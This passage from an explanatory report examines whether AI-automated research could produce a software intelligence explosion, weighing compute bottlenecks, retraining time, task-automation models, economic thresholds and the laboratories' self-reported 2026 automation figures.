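If E stays at 1 while the number of researchers grows without limit, 1/L approaches 0 and F approaches 2, so the extra researchers at most double the pace of research. The table shows how much this ceiling depends on ρ.

| ρ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a ρ of −0.2, at which unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. At −0.1, the limit would be 1,024-fold. A 30-fold speed-up would fit a year of today's progress into 12 days, but progress would then slow, because new ideas would keep getting harder to find after research output reached its ceiling.

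Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when an explosion is possible on a fixed stock of chips. If researchers and computation are good substitutes (ρ above 0), the usual condition applies: λ must be greater than β. If ρ is 0, λ multiplied by labour's share in research must be greater than β. With λ at 0.7, β at 0.5 and a labour share of one half, the product is 0.35, which is less than β, so there is no explosion. If they are poor substitutes (ρ below 0), an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

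They then tried to measure how well computation substitutes for researchers, using the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies respond to such a change by using a lot more computation per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so values above 1 mean good substitutes.

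Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured computation. When they counted raw computation, the elasticity was 2.58. At that value, doubling wages relative to the price of computation leads companies to use about six times as much computation per researcher. But because leading models grew, a test at nearly full scale used far more computation in 2024 than in 2014. When they instead counted how many such tests a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

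The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the wages for many of them come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research computation was a third of its training computation in every year. The estimate of 90 percent for OpenAI's experiments suggests that this ratio could be far off, although the two figures may be based on different ways of dividing the computation.

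### Could cleverer experiments get round the shortage?

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. In the formula, E would then grow along with L. If both double whenever efficiency doubles, F doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. The condition for an explosion is then again that λ is greater than β.

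The reply works if experiments of a fixed size remain informative. But laboratories also use better software to train more powerful models. If a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the best current model, experiments grow as fast as the software improves, and the number a laboratory can run stays the same. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion on fixed chips is impossible in that case, and that nobody yet knows whether useful experiments do have to grow with the best model.

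Researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But being able to extrapolate a thousandfold raises the number of useful experiments only once, and Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

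Past redesigns also give some reason to doubt that software could compound on fixed chips, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much larger at scale than in small tests. Josephson reports a similar pattern in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, where the improvements that help most at scale take the most computation to find and confirm. Eth and Davidson themselves suggest that past researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware. With fixed chips, researchers would have no new scale at which to find easy improvements.

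Automated researchers could also waste less computation by looking for bugs before each run, stopping an experiment as soon as the answer was clear and comparing every result with all the earlier ones. They might concentrate on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which need little computation. Some of these gains are limited, however. If half of all experiments fail because of bugs, fixing bugs can at most double the number of useful experiments.

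Another argument against a severe shortage is that progress has continued while the ratio of computation to researchers has changed by several factors of ten. If the two were very poor substitutes, a shortage of one should have halted progress by now. Davidson found this fairly convincing when a reader raised it, and it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is nearly full-scale experiments.

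### The time it takes to retrain

Even with enough computation for experiments, each new model takes time to train. Suppose a laboratory needs three months of research and three months of training for each generation. If AI did the research instantly, new generations would arrive only twice as often.

Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Laboratories could improve models without a full training run, and they could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If a training run takes two months and training efficiency then rises 30-fold, the laboratory could finish the next run in a third of the time and still give it ten times as much effective compute.

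If this happened every time, the runs would take 60, 20, 7 and 2 days, and an endless series of them would fit into three months. But the researchers would have to find another 30-fold improvement during each shorter run, with only a week for one and two days for the next. If each generation improved efficiency only threefold, and the laboratory used the whole gain to shorten training, the new model would be no more powerful than the old one.

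Ord doubts that generation times can shrink to zero, but shorter runs could still speed up progress greatly before reaching a minimum length.

### More researchers or better ones

In Jones's model, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli considers implausible. For example, the model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But if some tasks are beyond every student, adding students doesn't help.

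His own model therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on the tasks it has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

With unlimited AI labour, research can exceed what people would do alone by at most a factor of

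(1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the tasks can't replace one another at all, σ is 0, and automating 90 percent of them allows at most a tenfold gain. With Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61, the same 90 percent allows a gain of about 370-fold, because researchers can partly make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones.

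To estimate how quickly the share of work left to people is shrinking, he used METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He credited 46 percent of that growth to software. The rest came from more training computation, which is held fixed in this argument. He then used the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how research hours are divided between short and long tasks. On that basis, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. This step is probably the least secure, because METR's tasks may be a poor guide to how laboratory staff spend their hours.

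The baseline return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the return on efficiency, r in the table, is 1.07. Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

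His model includes only the computation that runs AI researchers, not the computation for experiments and training, so the 49 percent depends on the assumption that neither of those would prevent an explosion.

### A threshold that laboratories could measure

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, offers a test of whether progress will accelerate that doesn't require full automation. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling a model's effective compute raises this score by about 4.5 points. If the return on research is about 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points at least double the laboratory's research output, which works out to about 15 percent more research for each point.

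The economists then made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. In a survey by Anthropic, its staff reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point was worth

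4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent

which is below the threshold. The economists conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, though the effect of each point has probably been growing. An average over 16 points could hide a much larger effect from the last few.

This conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The return of 1 comes from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year while research inputs also triple. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research inputs still triple, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. But the economists think the staff's figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4 percent a point, which is below either threshold.

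The paper also explains how a real acceleration could stop early. If AI can improve only some parts of training, the other parts will soon limit the total gain. AI might also improve faster at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as programming and mathematics, but no faster than before at skills that are harder to check. The economists consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

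### What the laboratories reported in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from the companies trying to automate their own research. All the figures in the table are self-reported and come from the companies' own publications. Chan et al. and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collect these figures.

| Company | What it reported | Route concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI wrote over 80 percent of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 | any of the three, since code can serve them all |
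| Anthropic | engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | any of the three |
| Anthropic | AI did 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March | learning and redesign together |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time | learning or redesign, depending on the decision |
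| OpenAI | the share of research computation used for running coding models rose 100-fold in six months | existing hardware put to a new use |

The figures for code show that the work has changed, but they do not measure how much faster AI is improving. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines may be producing longer programs, more tests or more failed experiments. OpenAI's 100-fold rise shows that the company considers AI labour worth a growing share of its chips, but the starting level is unknown. The rise could have been from 0.1 to 10 percent of research computation, or from 0.01 to 1 percent.

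Anthropic's 26 percent is the most useful of these figures, because the company weighted 378 categories of research work by the staff time spent on each. By Amdahl's law, if AI did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. With Tadepalli's baseline for how far tasks can replace one another, the speedup would be at most about 2.2 times. AI also helps people with much of the other 74 percent, so the real gain could be larger. But the company has published neither the tasks nor their ratings, so outsiders can't check how many of the hardest tasks remain.

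Tests of the models show that people are still needed for some debugging. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Such bugs could hold up an automated laboratory even if AI wrote all its code.

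The published figures also omit the generation time, which is central to Ord's doubts about an explosion, and how much AI has shortened it.
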